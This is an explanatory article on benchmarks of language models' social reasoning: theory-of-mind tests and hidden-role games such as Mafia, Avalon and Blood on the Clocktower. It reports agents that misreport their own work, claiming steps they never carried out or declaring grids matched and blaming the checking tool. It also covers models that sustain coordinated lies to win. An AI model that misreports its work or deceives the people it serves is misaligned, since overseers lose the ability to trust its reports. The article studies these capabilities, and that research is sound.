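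In the art gallery, the right answer is Art Piece Title, which only the ally doesn't know. Bortoletto and colleagues don't report how often models chose each wrong option, but the most common was probably Material Source, which neither the ally nor the rival knows. Everybody knows the other two options, and a model that preferred such information should have done well in the obstructive task, where the speaker is hostile to everyone and the right answer is something everybody already knows. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 90B chose that answer less than a quarter of the time, so they are unlikely to have strongly preferred such information when the speaker had an ally.

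These scores are too low to be explained only by models forgetting about the rival. Title and Material Source are equally good for a speaker who cares only about her ally, so a model that ignored the rival would be indifferent between them and score about 50%. The models must have favored Material Source. They may have fallen back on the default attitude and treated the speaker as friendly to everyone, which would make Material Source the most useful piece to share because both colleagues lack it.

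The models may also have understood the conflict in another way. If Ruth at the bus stop liked Kate and disliked Owen, she might enjoy telling Kate something Owen didn't know. Telling Kate what Owen had already heard would give her no advantage over him. On this reading, Material Source gives the ally an advantage over the rival, and it is a sensible choice as long as the ally keeps the information to herself. The models would then have understood the mixed attitude and missed only that the ally would pass the information on. The published scores can't distinguish these explanations. But the code that Bortoletto and colleagues published can save a log of a model's answers, so anyone who reran these models could at least count how often they chose each wrong option.

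### The leak through the ally

Bortoletto and colleagues read model outputs to look for the cause. They report that the model usually took the speaker's attitudes into account. When it failed, it made the relay error, considering whom the speaker was addressing but overlooking that the ally would probably pass the information on to the rival.

ToM-SSI examines the outputs of only one model on this task, Llama 3.2 11B, chosen because it had the best percept score of the models with images. Llama answered 20.2% of the mixed intention questions and 40.2% of the belief questions correctly, so it often failed to identify what the rival lacked. The models that scored 3% to 7% almost always identified this correctly, so Llama's errors are a poor guide to theirs.

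The failed answer printed in the paper, about the art gallery, contains more than one mistake. Llama wrote that the speaker "will not share any information" with her rival, as though he could learn something only if she told him directly. That fits the relay error. But Llama also wrote that the ally already knows the Title, which is false. This ruled out Title, the right answer, and left Material Source as the only thing the ally could learn, so Llama might have chosen it even if it had accounted for the relay.

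The successful answer has a similar flaw. At a technology conference, the ally lacks two pieces of information, Future Trends and the Q&A Session, and the rival lacks only Future Trends. Llama correctly answers that the speaker will mention the Q&A Session. Its explanation includes ruling out options that would benefit the rival, but its final reason is, mistakenly, that the Q&A Session is the only piece the ally lacks. The explanation also omits the possibility that the ally might pass information on. If Llama had instead taken Future Trends to be the only piece the ally lacked, the same reasoning would have produced the wrong answer.

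The relay error therefore plausibly explains why models chose Material Source, and it fits the scores below chance. But the printed outputs don't establish it, because poor recall of who knows what explains them at least as well. Bortoletto and colleagues also don't report how many outputs contained each mistake.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best task

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results are the main evidence that mixed attitudes aren't hard for models in general. Given text, it had a strict score of 71.8% on the mixed task, compared with 73.3% for people, a difference well within the margin of error. On the intention question alone it scored 85.2%, 12 points above the human score, though people had to work from images. The mixed task was its best of the five, even though it is the hardest to pass by guessing. It did far worse when everyone was friendly and it had to predict whom an agent would approach,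 with strict scores of 42.5% and 13.2%.

GPT-4o showed a weaker version of the same pattern. With text, it did better on the mixed task than on the obstructive task or either movement task.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores with images suggest that it did more than compare the lists of who knows what, a shortcut that could also produce a high score. When it received an image in place of text, its intention score fell from 85.2% to 49.8% on the mixed task but rose slightly, from 95.2% to 97.8%, on the obstructive task. Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores moved in the same directions. The prompt includes the lists in both formats. Only the lists matter in the obstructive task, but in the mixed task it also matters whether the ally and the rival can talk. A model that relied on the lists alone should not have done so much worse on the mixed task with an image.

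Another comparison gives this view less support. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose its message by first working out whether the ally and the rival could talk, it should have chosen the right message more often in scenes where it answered the percept question correctly. With text, it got every belief question right, so its other three scores are enough to check this. It chose the right message in 85% of the scenes where its percept answer was right and in about 86% of the scenes where that answer was wrong. GPT-4o's scores also show no link between percept answers and message choice.

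However, a model given separate prompts may misread the grid or the wording in one prompt but not the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably paid attention to positions, but nobody has shown that it traced the information from the speaker to the ally and then to the rival.

### The hardest task was a friendly one

Leaving out Gemini 2.5 Flash, models with text had their lowest average strict score on the movement task with an unheard conversation, at 4.6%, which is about what guessing would give. They averaged 12.8% on both the mixed task and the movement task with one message, 13.9% on the obstructive task and 20.3% on the cooperative speaking task. The two movement tasks, in which everyone is friendly, therefore had the lowest average and the tied second-lowest.

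These averages don't show how widely scores varied on the mixed task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o account for nearly two thirds of the total, and the median score was only 3.5%. The median was 5.2% on the movement task with one message and 1.0% on the unheard conversation, a friendly task that was harder for a typical model than the mixed one.

The belief question makes the unheard conversation so difficult. In the newsroom, the reporter watching her two colleagues talk should conclude that they no longer lack any information, since each could tell the other the missing piece.

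Llama 3.2 11B answered that she thinks each colleague still lacks the piece of information they lacked at the start. Its stated reason was that neither had said their missing piece aloud. Bortoletto et al. trace most such errors to the model ignoring that agents can see one another's starting knowledge. In this output, though, Llama correctly lists what both colleagues knew at the start. It omits that each of them heard the other.

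With text, five models got none of these 400 belief questions right, another case of models consistently choosing a wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.2% and GPT-4o 19.8%. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 75.8%, came near the human score of 88.3%.

Some models may have noticed that the watching reporter could not hear the conversation and concluded that her beliefs had not changed, without considering what she could work out from seeing two friendly colleagues talk. Such a model would be right about her percepts but wrong about her second-order belief. This is the opposite of the usual mistake in false-belief tests, which is to assume that other people know whatever the reader knows. The usual mistake cannot be the problem here because the prompt reports both messages, so a model that credited the reporter with its own knowledge would have answered correctly.

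Many models still correctly predicted whom she would approach. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 76.2% of these intention questions correctly, but 3.2% of the belief questions. A model can pick the fourth reporter because she was left out of the conversation, without working out what the other two have learned. In this case, the strict score appropriately gives no credit for the prediction.

The movement task with one message produced a different consistent error. Qwen2-VL 72B got 91.0% of the belief questions right with text but only 3.2% of the intention questions, where guessing gives 33%. Gemma 2 9B scored 81.2% and 1.5%. In the design studio, Cleo and Dev can each tell Ana the one piece she still lacks, but she can teach Cleo more. If a model accounts for what Ana can learn but not for her wish to teach, it has no basis for choosing between them and may favour Dev, who knows more. This explanation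 is a guess, because the paper includes no outputs from these two models. Whatever the cause, the error occurs when everybody is on good terms.

This makes the scores of 3% to 7% on the mixed task less unusual than they first appear. Models of this generation often based their answers on one plausible factor and missed another that should have changed the answer. An agent with a mixed attitude always has two colleagues to consider, which gives a model more factors to miss. But a friendly agent who wants both to learn and to teach poses a similar problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had much more difficulty with that one.

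### Have newer models improved?

Nobody appears to have published ToM-SSI scores for models released in 2026. Bortoletto and colleagues last updated their data and code in February 2026 but added no new results. Their results for 2025 models also have an important gap, because they tested o4-mini only with images. Its intention scores suggest it could have done very well on the speaking tasks with text, where it would not have had to read positions from a picture.

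The closest substitute is a rerun of FANToM, a 2023 test based on conversations that people join and leave. Models have to work out who knows what, and the strictest score requires them to answer every such question about a conversation correctly. GPT-4, the best model of 2023, did this 12.3% of the time. In *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, GPT-5.5 reached 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all passed 60%. The human score was 87.5%. The rerun used a fifth of the original conversations and replaced the original scoring program with a language model, so its figures are not exactly comparable with those from 2023. However, the change in scoring is unlikely to explain a gain of 55 points.

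One remaining error resembles the mistake in the newsroom. GPT-5.5 sometimes left people out of a list of those who knew something because nobody had explicitly confirmed that they knew it, even though they had been present when it came up. In another conversation, Claude Opus 4.8 credited a latecomer with knowing what the group had discussed before he arrived.

These gains suggest that newer models would do much better on the unheard conversation, which is also hard because it requires tracking who has learned what. The gains are weaker evidence about the mixed task, because the people in FANToM are making small talk and none of the questions depends on one of them wanting another to stay ignorant.

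## A hidden obstructor among teammates in Minecraft: SoMi-ToM

ToM-SSI's prompts describe the speaker's attitude, so a model doesn't have to infer who is friendly. *SoMi-ToM*, a benchmark by Xianzhe Fan and colleagues, includes scenes in which one agent hides her attitude from the other two. The scenes are set in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather blocks of wood and stone and turn them into tools and furniture.

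GPT-4o controls three agents, Jack, Jane and John, that have to craft something together, such as two boats or a stone pickaxe. For each agent, the model receives the current view, the conversation so far and the result of the agent's last action. The model replies with a remark and a command, for example to collect three oak logs. The agents divide the work among themselves.

Everyone cooperates in 20 of the 35 tasks. In the other 15, Jane has instructions to hinder the task without telling the others. Her prompt suggests that she distract them with irrelevant talk, take away the crafting table, place blocks in their way, or ask them for a log or a plank. Every object in the benchmark requires a crafting table, which takes four planks to make. Making two boats takes another ten. Each log yields four planks, so the team needs at least four logs. If Jack gives Jane one of them, someone has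 to collect another.

Jane hinders both teammates, so her attitude is obstructive rather than mixed. Jack and John know only that they are making something together, so they have a false belief about Jane's social goal. Fan and colleagues had also tried tasks in which the agents obstructed one another, but dropped them because the tasks took too long and the agents seldom completed them. The benchmark uses two of the 729 possible patterns of help and hindrance among three agents.

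It is unclear how much Jane got in the way. A task counts as complete when the agents have crafted the object, so she never stopped the team altogether. The number of questions about a task depended on how long it lasted, and the obstructed tasks averaged 28 questions, compared with 31.5 for the cooperative ones. The obstructed tasks may have involved simpler objects, but nothing in these figures suggests that Jane slowed the others down.

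### Inside the game and watching from outside

The benchmark has 1,050 first-person questions, each with three options, so guessing would score 33%. The model takes the place of one agent partway through a task and answers questions about what that agent believes it or a teammate has. The model gets the conversation, the crafting rules and, on average, two or three screenshots. It also gets the game's feedback on its own actions, such as how many logs it has collected. It doesn't see the other agents' feedback, so a model in Jack's place has to work out what Jane is holding from what she says and does.

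Fan and colleagues checked the right answers against the game's inventory records, which is an odd standard for questions about belief. If Jane had five logs and told Jack she had none, he might reasonably believe her, but the records would show five. Unless the three experts who annotated the answers allowed for such cases, the questions test whether Jack is right about the wood, which can differ from what he would believe. None of the questions is about what Jane herself believes or wants.

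The other 175 questions are from a third-person view. The model watches a video of a whole task, one and a half to eight minutes long, with captions showing the conversation and the feedback to all three agents. It then answers five questions: what the final goal was, who first crafted a certain item, and what Jack, Jane and John each did.

### Scores up to early 2025

The first table gives first-person scores for models that reasoned step by step.

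| | Own holdings | Others' holdings | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.9% | 89.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o | 70.3% | 54.1% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.9% | 55.1% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.0% | 54.3% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 52.6% | 46.6% | 48.6% |
| InternVL2.5 78B | 52.0% | 40.8% | 44.6% |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 36.0% | 34.4% | 35.0% |

Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from 35.6% to 59.5%, although it had lowered the score on MuMA-ToM. Fan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the calculations these questions require, which suggests that much of the first-person test involves routine calculation.

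Every model in the table was more accurate about its own holdings than about those of its teammates. The gap was 16 points for GPT-4o and only 3 for people. Some gap is expected, because an agent gets direct reports about itself and has to infer the rest. People were evidently much better at this inference.

The models did better with the videos:

| | Final goal | Who crafted it first | Jack's actions | Jane's actions | John's actions | All |
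|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 85.7% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o | 91.4% | 80.0% | 85.7% | 82.9% | 74.3% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 97.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% | 71.4% | 65.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 82.9% | 68.6% | 77.1% | 68.6% | 79.4% |
| InternVL2.5 78B | 85.7% | 57.1% | 82.9% | 68.6% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.1% | 60.0% | 74.3% | 71.4% | 54.3% | 71.4% |

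The gap between people and GPT-4o is uncertain. Three people answered each question in a sample of one fifth of the questions, which gave only 105 human answers about the videos. GPT-4o was given only 25 still images from each video, about one every ten seconds, so it must have missed many of the captions.

John's actions were the hardest to follow, both for people and for the models on average. Fan and colleagues suggest that he may have appeared or spoken less. Jane's actions should have been the hardest if obstruction made an agent harder to follow. The result is only weak evidence against that idea, since Jane is an ordinary teammate in 20 of the 35 videos, but no other published scores report her separately.

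### Taking a plan for an act

Fan and colleagues read the models' step-by-step answers to find out what went wrong. They give examples of each kind of error but no counts, so readers can't tell which kind was most common.

One error was treating an agent's stated plan as a completed action. In one example, an agent announces that it will make the crafting table once it has the logs, and enters the command to collect three. Later it mentions that it has two. Models tended to rely on the first message and conclude that the agent had three logs, even though the prompt included a warning that the command only starts the collecting and does not guarantee the result.

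Fan and colleagues classify another example as an error of detail, but it looks like the same mistake. A model given a video concluded that John had placed a chest on the ground, when he had only made the chest and said he would place it next.

Models can make a similar mistake about a single sentence, even with no teammates to track. Ma and Miyao (2026), in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, told seven small models that a carpenter was building a gazebo and had them judge whether he built it. The right answer is that nobody can tell. On 100 such sentences, six of the seven models answered "true" at least 94% of the time. When the sentence added that something had interrupted the work, such as a storm that destroyed the frame, the models still answered "true" in 46% to 75% of cases. Ma and Miyao suspect that this comes from the models' training texts, which tend to mention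 a goal when somebody goes on to reach it.

An action in progress is closer to completion than one that has only been promised, and larger models may not show the same tendency. Still, the result suggests that a model could misjudge Jane's promises without finding her motives particularly hard to infer.

Models also overlooked feedback about their own actions. In one example, Jack tries to collect three logs and the game reports that he has found only two, but a model in his place answers that he has three. In *PARLEY* (2026), a more recent benchmark in which agents solve puzzles together, two agents were trying to make their grids identical. When a checking tool reported one remaining difference, they declared that the grids matched perfectly and blamed the tool. These agents had noticed the feedback, so making it more prominent might not have helped them.

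In a third kind of error, models did not subtract the materials used in crafting. When an agent with 12 planks made a crafting table and had 8 left, models still counted 12. This error does not involve reasoning about other minds, but it produces a wrong answer to a question about what an agent believes she has.

### What an obstructor could gain from it

Suppose Jane says that she will fetch the logs and then wanders off. A teammate who assumes she is getting them will count her logs as part of the supply and start on something else. The team loses time without Jane saying anything false about the world. In MuMA-ToM, Michael could expose Jessica's lie about the beer by opening the fridge. But Jane's promise becomes suspicious only after enough time has passed, and by then she can say that she couldn't find any trees.

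Jane's prompt does not tell her to break promises, and Fan and colleagues do not report that she did. Even if she had, a teammate who noticed would have reason to hesitate before suspecting her, because sincere agents also fail to do what they announce. In a sample conversation from the benchmark, Jack, who is always cooperative, says he has the logs and will turn them into planks, but the game's response shows that he doesn't have the wood. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) calls this an execution hallucination, in which an agent claims to have completed a step it never carried out.

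Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that Jane is obstructing. Suppose also that a sincere agent fails to do what it announced 30% of the time, and an obstructive one 60% of the time. One such failure raises the probability that Jane is obstructing to 33%. Taking away the crafting table while others need it is much stronger evidence. If a sincere agent would do this 1% of the time and an obstructive one 30% of the time, seeing Jane do it raises the probability from 20% to 88%.

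An observer who mistakes plans for actions does not notice that Jane has broken her promise, so the probability stays at 20% however often she fails to deliver. The error would protect Jane because her teammates would rely on her and miss the evidence that might turn them against her.

### Who took the crafting table?

The stronger evidence is useful only if the observer knows who took the table. Fan and colleagues found that models watching the videos sometimes confused the agents, for instance mistaking Jack for John. A model that misidentified who took the table could become 88% sure that the wrong agent was the obstructor.

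The error also occurs outside Minecraft. *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and colleagues, 2026) used whole episodes of three television series to test whether models can follow one person. The models had to choose the order in which a named character changes outfits. The researchers then replaced the name with another character's and changed nothing else. Since the characters dress differently, the answer should usually change, but three small open models changed their answers only 4% to 31% of the time, depending on the model and the series.

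In episodes of *The Big Bang Theory*, the models changed their answers in 7% to 17% of cases when the new character had the same gender as the old one, and in 20% to 43% when the gender differed. They apparently detected whether the question was about a man or a woman but could seldom tell Sheldon from Howard. Subtitles did not help. Giving one model twice as many frames improved its recognition of clothes and raised its accuracy by about nine points, but did not make it more responsive to the name or better at recognising who wore the clothes.

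Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61% on the original questions, compared with 38% for the best of the small models. Al-Ratrout and colleagues could afford to run only a few of the name swaps on it, so it is less clear how well it follows a named person. Identity remains a relative weakness in newer models. In *Tracking the Truth* (2026), a test of how consistently models answer questions about videos, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5% on identity and between 64% and 71% on the other three kinds of question.

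A model can also make the opposite mistake and split one person into several. *Addressing the ID-Matching Challenge in Long Video Captioning* (2025) reports that GPT-4o does this when it describes long videos. This mistake would help a covert obstructor almost as much as blaming someone else would. Jane might chatter while the others are planning, block John's path and then take the table. Each act could have an innocent explanation, so the case against her depends on recognizing that the same person did all three.

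The captions in SoMi-ToM name each speaker, which should make identities easier to follow than in a television episode. But when an agent takes a table without speaking, a viewer may have little more than the picture to identify the agent.

### Steps and goals

Models had less trouble identifying the team's final goal. Some of them mistook an early step for the goal. One took the agents' wood gathering to mean that the goal was to collect logs, although the video ends with a boat. Another inferred that a team making three doors meant to build a house, although there is no mention of a house in the video.

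Jane could benefit from the first of these mistakes. An observer who believes the team only wants logs will see nothing wrong when she asks Jack for one, since the team still has the wood. The request is a hindrance only because Jack needs the log for the next step. To recognise this, an observer has to know the whole sequence from log to boat and which step the team has reached.

### The missing question about Jane

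*SoMi-ToM* contains covert obstruction but does not test whether a model can detect it. None of its questions are about whether Jane is obstructing, whereas MuMA-ToM includes questions about social goals. The question about the final goal is framed as if all three agents want the same thing. In 15 of the videos, the expected answer is the object that Jack and John are trying to make and Jane is trying to delay. Gemini 2.0 Flash named the right object in all 35 videos, including these 15, but it could have done so without detecting Jane's obstruction.

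The results also don't show whether obstruction made the other questions harder. The obstructed tasks account for 420 of the first-person questions and 75 of the third-person ones, but neither the main tables nor the appendix gives separate scores for them. The overall scores can't answer this either. GPT-4o made about 425 errors in the first-person test, more than the number of questions about obstructed tasks, so its score is compatible with almost any difference between obstructed and unobstructed tasks.

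The dataset is public, so scoring the two groups separately would be an easy first step. For a fair comparison, though, the agents would have to make the same objects with and without an obstructor, since a stone pickaxe takes many more steps than a boat.

Testing whether a model can detect the obstructor would require new questions. Researchers could show the model a video from an obstructed task, then ask what Jane wanted and, separately, what Jack thought she wanted. The right answers would be that she wanted the team to fail and that Jack thought she wanted to help. People would have to try the questions first, because Jane may not have done anything a viewer could notice, even though she was instructed to obstruct.

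## Games with secret teams: Avalon, Among Us and Blood on the Clocktower

Jane's teammates in Minecraft had no reason to suspect that anyone was working against them, but players of a hidden-role game know from the start that someone is. A small group of players know who their partners are and pretend to belong to the larger group, most of whom know only their own roles. The small group are the mafia in Mafia, the werewolves in Werewolf, the Spies in Avalon and the Impostors in Among Us. The other players try to identify them through discussion and votes.

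Every player in such a game wants some of the others to succeed and some to fail. A Spy is for her fellow Spy and against the rest, but pretends to want what they want. An ordinary player doesn't know who is on her side. The teams are fixed, so there are few possibilities to consider, as with Shum and colleagues' hunters. But Spies are hard to identify because they choose their actions to look like everyone else's, which the hunters had no reason to do.

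In Among Us, players move around a map as well as talk. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the game's two alternating phases. In the first, Crewmates carry out tasks while Impostors try to kill them unnoticed. In the second, the players meet, discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to eject. One player's account of where he was can therefore contradict what another says he saw, and either of them may be lying.

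### Sixty ways to deal the roles

A program can find the traitors without using language. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepRole, which plays five-player Avalon but neither reads nor writes messages.

In this version of Avalon, three players belong to the Resistance and two are Spies. In each round, a player proposes two or three people for a mission, and all five vote openly on the proposal. If a majority approves, each person on the mission secretly chooses success or failure. Resistance members must choose success, and the mission fails if anyone chooses failure. Everyone learns how many people chose failure, but not who. The Spies win if three missions fail.

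If three missions succeed, the Spies can still win by identifying Merlin, a Resistance member who has known everyone's role from the start. One Spy, the Assassin, makes the guess. Merlin must therefore use what he knows to help the Resistance without revealing who he is.

There are ten possible pairs of Spies. Either Spy may be the Assassin and any of the three Resistance members may be Merlin, which makes 60 assignments of roles. DeepRole keeps a probability for each of them and updates it with Bayes' rule:

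P(roles | events) ∝ P(roles) × C × ∏ P(player's actions | what that player would know)

C is 0 if the events make the assignment impossible and 1 otherwise. The product runs over the five players, and each term is the probability that a player with that role would have acted as that player did. This is inverse planning again. Two of DeepRole's four creators had also worked on the experiment with the hunters.

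DeepRole takes these probabilities from its own strategy, so it assumes that the others play much as it would. It works out the strategy by counterfactual regret minimisation, a method from computer poker. The program goes through the possible continuations many times, each time shifting each player's strategy towards the actions that would have served that player better. The full game is too large to search, so neural networks estimate who will win from positions further ahead.

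Suppose player E is an ordinary member of the Resistance. She knows the Spies are one of the six pairs among A, B, C and D. A proposes himself and B for a mission, C votes for the proposal, and the mission fails because exactly one of its members chooses failure. The probabilities here are invented. A Spy votes for a mission 90% of the time if it includes a Spy and 30% if it doesn't, and a Resistance member votes for it 50% of the time. A Spy on a mission chooses failure 70% of the time. The table leaves out the other votes and Merlin's knowledge.

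| Spies | Before | Probability of C's vote | Probability of one failure | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 16.7% | 0.5 | 0.42 | 9.7% |
| A and C | 16.7% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 29.0% |
| A and D | 16.7% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 16.1% |
| B and C | 16.7% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 29.0% |
| B and D | 16.7% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 16.1% |
| C and D | 16.7% | 0.3 | 0 | 0% |

Adding up the rows for each player gives a 55% chance that A is a Spy, 55% for B, 58% for C and 32% for D. C is now the leading suspect, even though he did not go on the mission, because he voted for a team that turned out to include a Spy.

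The last row shows why the formula needs C, the factor that rules out impossible assignments. If players C and D were the Spies, A and B would both have chosen success, and the mission would have succeeded. DeepRole estimates each player's behaviour separately, so without this factor it would assign some probability to a pair that cannot be the Spies. When Serrino and colleagues made versions of DeepRole play one another, the version without this deduction was the weakest.

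### A silent player among people who talk

DeepRole also played 2,189 games with people on a website for Avalon. The people knew which players were programs and could chat freely. The table shows how often the fifth player in a group won, counting games played on either side.

| Fifth player | With four DeepRoles | With four people |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRole | 46.9% | 60.0% |
| A person | 38.8% | 48.1% |

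DeepRole's advantage over human players is well established when the other four players are DeepRoles. It is less certain when the other four are people, because DeepRole played only 80 such games and was a Spy in 43 of them, instead of the expected 32. Spies win more often than the Resistance, so the extra Spy games favoured DeepRole. With 32 Spy games, its win rate would have been about 58%. That is 10 points above the human rate, with a standard error of about 6 points.

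In games where three missions succeeded, DeepRole's probabilities quickly identified the Spies, although it had never trained on human play. When three missions failed, this was often because it had given the wrong players a high probability of being Spies. Its estimates improved over the course of a game even when it only observed people playing, so votes and missions alone reveal a good deal about who is on which side. DeepRole did not use the players' conversation, and nobody knows how much better it would have done if it had.

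### One liar, one witness, one judge

Language models depend much more on what players say. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) tests how they interpret it in a version of Mafia with a single debate, played by a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. During the night, the mafioso kills one villager and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors then exchange two rounds of short public messages and vote on whom to arrest. The mafioso and the detective usually accuse each other, which leaves the decision to the surviving villager.

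Ten models, all since superseded, played 14,000 games. To score a model in one role, Costa and Vicente had a second model play both other roles, and repeated this with five different models. The table shows the average results for seven of the ten models. Each figure comes from 500 games, and a villager who guessed at random would win about half of them.

| | Wins as mafioso (deceiving) | Wins as detective (disclosing) | Wins as villager (detecting) |
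|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 35% | 73% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 72% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40% | 71% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 33% | 63% | 63% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28% | 74% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 23% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 71% | 54% |

Across all ten models, wins as mafioso and wins as villager had a correlation of about 0.6, so better deceivers were usually better detectors too. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 Mini were exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4 was as good a liar as Grok 3 Mini but little better than a coin toss at recognising one. GPT-5 Mini was the best at convincing others of the truth but mediocre at recognising when someone else was telling it.

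Costa and Vicente summarise the game in a formula for p, the probability that the mafia wins:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

Here m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d the detective's skill at disclosing and v the villager's skill at detecting. If m − d is −1, the mafia wins 27% of games when v is 1 and 12% when v is 2. If v is 0, the villager guesses and the mafia wins half the games. On combinations it had not been fitted to, the formula's squared error was about a quarter of that from always predicting 50%.

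It also shows that v is an odd measure of detection. If the mafioso argues better than the detective, so that m − d is +1, raising v from 1 to 2 raises the mafia's chances from 73% to 88%. A villager with a high v responds strongly to the more convincing case, which leads to the right vote only if the honest player makes that case. Llama 3.1 8B often failed to do so, and in 70% of its games as detective, it never revealed its role. With Llama as detective, Grok 3 Mini, the best detector, as villager and another copy of Grok as mafioso, the town won only 28 games out of 100. Grok's skill at detection clearly did not make up for Llama's weakness as detective, though Llama's own votes may also have contributed to the losses.

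### True statements from a liar

Costa and Vicente print several games that they picked for being amusing, so the mistakes in them may not be typical. In one, Bob, the detective, correctly accuses Alice. Alice replies that she is the real detective and that her investigation showed Diana to be a villager. Diana, played by DeepSeek V3.1, is a villager. She takes Alice's accurate claim about her role as confirmation of Alice's story and votes against Bob.

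But Alice could have said this without investigating anyone. She knew that she was the only mafioso, and Bob had just announced that he was the detective, so Diana had to be the villager. Because a liar could have made the statement as easily as an honest detective, it should not have changed Diana's mind. Diana checked whether the statement was true but overlooked how Alice could have known it.

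The models also treated detectives' claims as suspicious whether they came early or late. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 questioned why a detective would reveal herself so quickly, wrote that it was leaning towards believing her, and then voted to have her arrested. In a longer game, DeepSeek V3.1 rejected a detective's claim because he had waited to make it. Each objection sounds reasonable by itself, but a villager who accepts both will distrust every detective who comes forward.

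### Deceiving and detecting

Shi and colleagues suggested that language models can lie more easily than they can recognise a lie. Mafiosi and Spies have a further advantage because they know who is on which side and do not have to infer anyone's social goal.

Several earlier tests with hidden-role games fit that suggestion. *WOLF* (2025), a benchmark based on Werewolf, cites one in which models lied readily but fell for others' lies, and another in which GPT-4 could play its role in Among Us but was poor at detecting lies. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, had language models play a text version of the game and gave them a separate rating for deception. The post introducing the paper suggests that the leading models of the time won more games because they were better at deceiving, not at detecting deception.

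An outside judge can also measure deception. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, 2026), GPT-4o played 35 games of Mafia, and GPT-4 Turbo then read the transcripts, without being told the roles, and guessed who the mafia were. It guessed less accurately than it did for 28 games between people. GPT-4o may be a better liar than most people. Or its innocent players may have been harder to tell from the mafia, because one model wrote everybody's lines, possibly in much the same style.

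### Blood on the Clocktower

The most recent evidence on leading models comes from *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, a hobby project by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026). Patel spent about $20,000 on matches of Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Mafia. The evil players know one another, and one of them, the Demon, kills somebody every night. Each day the players vote on whom to execute, and the good team wins if it executes the Demon. Every character has its own power, and many good characters receive clues. A clue can be false because the rules made it so or because a player lied.

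Patel ranked the models using 386 games, each between a good team made up entirely of copies of one model and an evil team made up entirely of copies of another. He rated them in Elo points, a scale from chess on which a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first, about 430 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. A lead of that size corresponds to winning 92% of games between the two.

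According to Blanco's (2026) summary of Patel's results, *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, OpenAI's models lead because of how they play on the good side. They were more sceptical of isolated evidence and therefore harder to fool. On the evil side, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were nearly level. In the earlier finding about Among Us, by contrast, the stronger models stood out as deceivers. The games and the models are both different, so it would be rash to infer a trend, but skill at detecting deception now seems to separate at least these two companies' models.

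The evil teams could carry out plans that took several days of play. In one game, Astra's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who receives clues about who is evil. A teammate whose power would outlast his death whispered to the Demon, asking to be accused. The town executed the teammate, and a good player with the power to identify the dead confirmed that he had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player, and evil won.

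The town, played by Claude Opus 5.5, made a mistake much like Diana's. The accusation was true, but the Demon had known that all along. It was evidence of loyalty only because evil players seldom sacrifice one another, and the more often they do, the weaker such evidence is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the town thinks there is a 25% chance that the supposed Investigator is evil, and that a real Investigator would make such an accusation 90% of the time. If an evil player would do so 10% of the time, the chance that this one is evil falls to 4%. If an evil player would do so half the time, the chance falls only to 16%, which is too high for the town to stop watching her.

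In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played evil against Claude Opus 4.6. The town had correctly settled on the Demon. One of his teammates would secretly become the new Demon if he died, so she joined in accusing him and proposed that, if the game continued after his execution, the town should next execute a player who claimed to be the Saint. Executing the real Saint makes the good team lose immediately. The player really was the Saint, but he called the proposal a "fair deal". He seems to have reasoned that the game would end if the accused was the Demon. He overlooked that the rules allow a teammate to become the new Demon.

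Despite the skill in these plays, Patel finds that current models are still limited in reasoning and planning over a long game. His test is informal, but a gap of 430 points is unlikely to be due to chance, and a few games are enough to prove that models can sustain a shared lie under questioning. Because Patel chose the games for being striking, they can't be used to estimate how often models manage this. The good side's results also reflect a group's judgement, since each team was filled with copies of one model. Copies may share the same blind spots, and a mixed group might catch a lie that all of them miss. Blanco reports that 538 games are online with every player's private reasoning, so others could count the successes and errors.

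### What a win rate measures

When all five players in a game of Avalon were DeepRole, the program won 66% of the time as a Spy and 34% as a member of the Resistance. It was equally skilled on both sides, so the difference comes from the rules. In Costa and Vicente's version of Mafia, the deceiver won only 35% of the time. Comparing a model's win rate as a traitor with its win rate as an ordinary player therefore doesn't show whether it deceives better than it detects. It is more useful to compare different models in the same role, facing the same opponents.

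Even then, winning depends on much more than understanding other players. In Costa and Vicente's games, detectives who spoke last won 72% of the time, compared with 65% overall, and speaking last raised the mafiosi's win rate by 6 percentage points. Players named Bob won about 2 percentage points more often than players named Diana. When Costa and Vicente replaced their prompt of about 800 words with a 12-word one, the models' scores as deceivers correlated at only about 0.5 with their original scores.

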